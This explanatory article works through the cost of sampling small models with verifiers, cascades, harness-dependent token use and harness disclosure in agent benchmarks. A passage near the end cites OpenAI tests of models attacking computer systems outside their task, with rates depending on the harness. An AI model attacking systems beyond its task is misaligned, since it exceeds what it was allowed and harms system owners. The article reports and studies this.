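Suppose a question takes 1,000 tokens and a model writes 2,000 tokens in reply. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models, lists the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 at $0.08 per million tokens read and $0.13 per million written, so one sample costs 0.034 cents. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40 per million and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, so a sample of the same length costs 8.8 cents from Astra and 2.2 cents from Sol.

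A verifier then reads the question and each solution, 3,000 tokens in all, and writes a 200-token verdict. If a sample costs s, a check costs v and the large model's answer costs L, the saving disappears at

n = L / (s + v).

For each OpenAI model, the table gives the largest number of samples that costs less than one answer from that model. The prices for two of the verifiers, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, come from OpenAI's rate card for business customers.

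| Verifier | Cost per checked sample | Samples for less than one Astra answer | Samples for less than one Sol answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (voting) | 0.034 cents | 258 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.061 cents | 145 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.074 cents | 118 | 29 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.434 cents | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.834 cents | 10 | 2 |

The small model's samples are so cheap that the cost comparison depends on the verifier. A check by Terra costs nearly 12 times as much as the sample it checks. Voting with up to 258 samples costs less than Astra, but votes usually settle within a few dozen samples, so most of the rest would not change the result.

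A cheaper procedure is also no use if its answers are worse. Suppose the small model and Terra do as well as the model and tests in the earlier false-positive example. Ten samples, which cost 4.3 cents, would then give a 69% chance of a correct result. Twenty samples cost nearly as much as Astra's answer, and no number of samples would raise the chance above 71%.

The developer can save more by stopping at the first accepted answer. With a limit of ten attempts and Terra accepting 28% of them, the developer needs an average of 3.4 attempts, which cost 1.5 cents. But the attempts have to run one after another. If a sample takes 20 seconds and a check takes 5, the average wait is 86 seconds and the longest is 250. Running all ten at once takes about 25 seconds but costs the full 4.3 cents.

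The large model's price also depends on how quickly the answer is needed. OpenAI charges double for its fast mode and takes 40% off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. The discount brings the Astra answer down to 5.3 cents, so a developer who can tolerate a slow procedure should compare its cost with the discounted price.

These break-even points go out of date quickly. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell in July 2026 from $1 and $6 per million tokens to $0.20 and $1.20. With Luna as the verifier, the cut raises the break-even point against Astra's current price from 19 samples to 74.

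### Cheap tokens, but more of them

The example assumes both models write answers of the same length. If the small model writes 10,000 tokens per sample and Terra has to read them all, the break-even point against Astra falls from 20 samples to 6.

*Switchcraft* (2026) found that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 cost 29% more per request than OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, even though Qwen's listed price was lower. Qwen's tokenizer split the input into about twice as many tokens, and the model wrote longer outputs. *OckBench* (2025) calls this kind of extra cost an "overthinking tax" and uses the Qwen3.5 family as its example.

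With reasoning switched on, most of the cost of a run comes from reasoning that the user may never see. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports a median share of 94.7%. On 500 of the hardest MATH questions, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models made far fewer errors than other models but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long.

Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones, which makes an unreliable model more expensive than its success rate suggests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of software repair, the typical failed run generated 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. A model that succeeds 40% of the time makes an average of 2.5 attempts per success. If each failure costs 1.8 times as much as a success, the developer pays for the equivalent of 3.7 successful runs for each success.

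### Do harnesses differ 40-fold in cost?

The harness also affects how many tokens a model uses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. They divided all the tokens used, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks solved:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
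|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though success rates under the three harnesses differed by at most 8 points. The number of turns was similar, so the extra tokens came from longer turns.

Part of the 40-fold difference in token use is probably an artefact of counting. Goose's figures come to about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and the record so far on every turn, and 750 tokens is very little for all that. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different kind of counter, and they list accounting differences among the likely causes, though they consider the 40-fold ratio robust. They used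 the same counting method for OpenHands and OpenCode, which differ by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found differences of that smaller size. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number under all three harnesses. Cost may vary less than token use, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for such text. A twofold difference could still cancel much of a small model's saving, so a cost comparison has to use the harness the developer will run.

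### Training a small model in order to sample from it

Developers who know they will sample many answers can plan for it when they train the model. The usual rule for making the best use of training compute, known as Chinchilla, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds that compute to the calculation.

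Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and drawing k samples takes about 2Nk operations per token. If the sampling budget is fixed at C operations per token, k = C/(2N), so a model half the size gets twice as many samples. Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, to 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They found that the best use of fixed training and sampling budgets was a much smaller model than the Chinchilla scaling rule gives, trained on far more text.

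Tests on real models confirmed this. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model reached 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for a 455-million-parameter model with the same training and sampling budgets. By the formulas above, the smaller model had about 3,000 training tokens per parameter and 27 samples, while the larger one had about 20 tokens per parameter and 2 samples.

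This comparison accounts for compute, which many others fail to do. But scoring by pass@k assumes a perfect verifier that uses no compute. On the other three established benchmarks, both the smaller and larger models scored below 2% until Roberts and colleagues trained them further on those tasks. The smaller models still scored higher after that training. All the models were tiny, and the larger ones were trained with no more compute than the smaller ones. Frontier models are trained with far more, so the law is more useful to a company deciding what to train than as evidence that existing small models can catch up.

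### Cascades: using the large model only when needed

A developer may not need a small model to match a large one. In a cascade, the small model attempts every task first, and the large model takes over when a check rejects the attempt. If the small model's attempt and the check together cost c, the large model costs L, and the check accepts a share a of the attempts, the average cost per task is c + (1 − a)L. This is less than the cost of using the large model alone whenever a is greater than c/L. With Qwen3.5 as the small model, Terra as the verifier and Astra as the large model, the break-even share is about 5%.

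Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, compared the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash with the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 on software repair. On easy tasks, the smaller model solved 62% and the larger one 77%. On hard tasks, the smaller model solved 2% and the larger one 36%.

| | Large model only | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 71.2% | 73.4% |
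| GPU-hours, all tasks | 2,585 | 2,160 |
| GPU-hours, easy tasks | 821 | 546 |
| Average time per task | 41.6 minutes | 84.5 minutes |

The cascade reduced computing time by 16.4% overall and 33.5% on easy tasks, but doubled the wait because the large model restarted every failed task. Shortening the small model's time limit to 30 minutes cut the average wait to 65.5 minutes but saved less computing time. Zhou and colleagues recommend cascades for work that runs in the background. Using known difficulty labels to send each task straight to the right model would have saved only slightly more computing time, 17.9%.

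However, Zhou and colleagues simulated the cascade from recorded runs and used the benchmark's own tests to decide when the small model had failed. A developer fixing a new fault has no such tests. With the benchmark's tests and a long enough time limit, the cascade solves every task that either model solved, so it could not have scored lower than the large model alone.

Whether a cascade is more reliable than the large model alone can depend on how often its check accepts wrong answers. In an invented example, a small model solves 50% of tasks, and a large one solves 95% of those and 55% of the rest, or 75% in total. With a perfect check, the cascade solves 77.5%. If the check also accepts a fifth of the small model's wrong answers, those tasks never reach the large model, and the cascade solves 72%. It is then cheaper but less reliable than the large model alone.

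The choice of small model depends on cost as well as accuracy. Zhou and colleagues rejected the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 because it took so many turns that it cost more to run, even though it solved more tasks than any other model under 40 billion parameters.

### Reporting the harness with the score

None of the fairness checks is possible unless researchers report what they ran. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose that every agent's score come with a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, step and context limits, retry and stopping rules, output checks, and points where a person must approve an action. To compare models, researchers should either use one harness for all of them or test at least two models under at least two harnesses.

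They support this with a crossed experiment on 100 software repair tasks, with two runs of each combination:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. They also count six cases, out of a possible nine, in which two models swap ranks between harnesses. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts, so some of the swaps are probably luck.

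Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that had similar scores and harnesses that were meant to differ, which makes the harness look important. They accept that their argument does not cover cases where one model is far more capable than the other, which is often true of a large model and a small one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that the harness had little effect on accuracy for two of its three models, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one harness than under the other two. Readers can't tell in advance whether the harness will matter, so disclosing it is worthwhile even if harnesses usually matter less than Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue.

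Safety results can also depend on the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI tests of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. The measured attack rate could be more than 100 times lower with the finished product's harness and instructions than in OpenAI's research set-up, though that figure applies to only one evaluation.

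Disclosing the harness does not fix a flawed test. In the trade-records benchmark where the harness made the decisions, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that invented records scored as high as correct ones because the scoring program checked only their form. Claims about cost also require more disclosure than the harness alone. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers publish the hardware, price list and test date so that others can work out what each result cost and how long it took.
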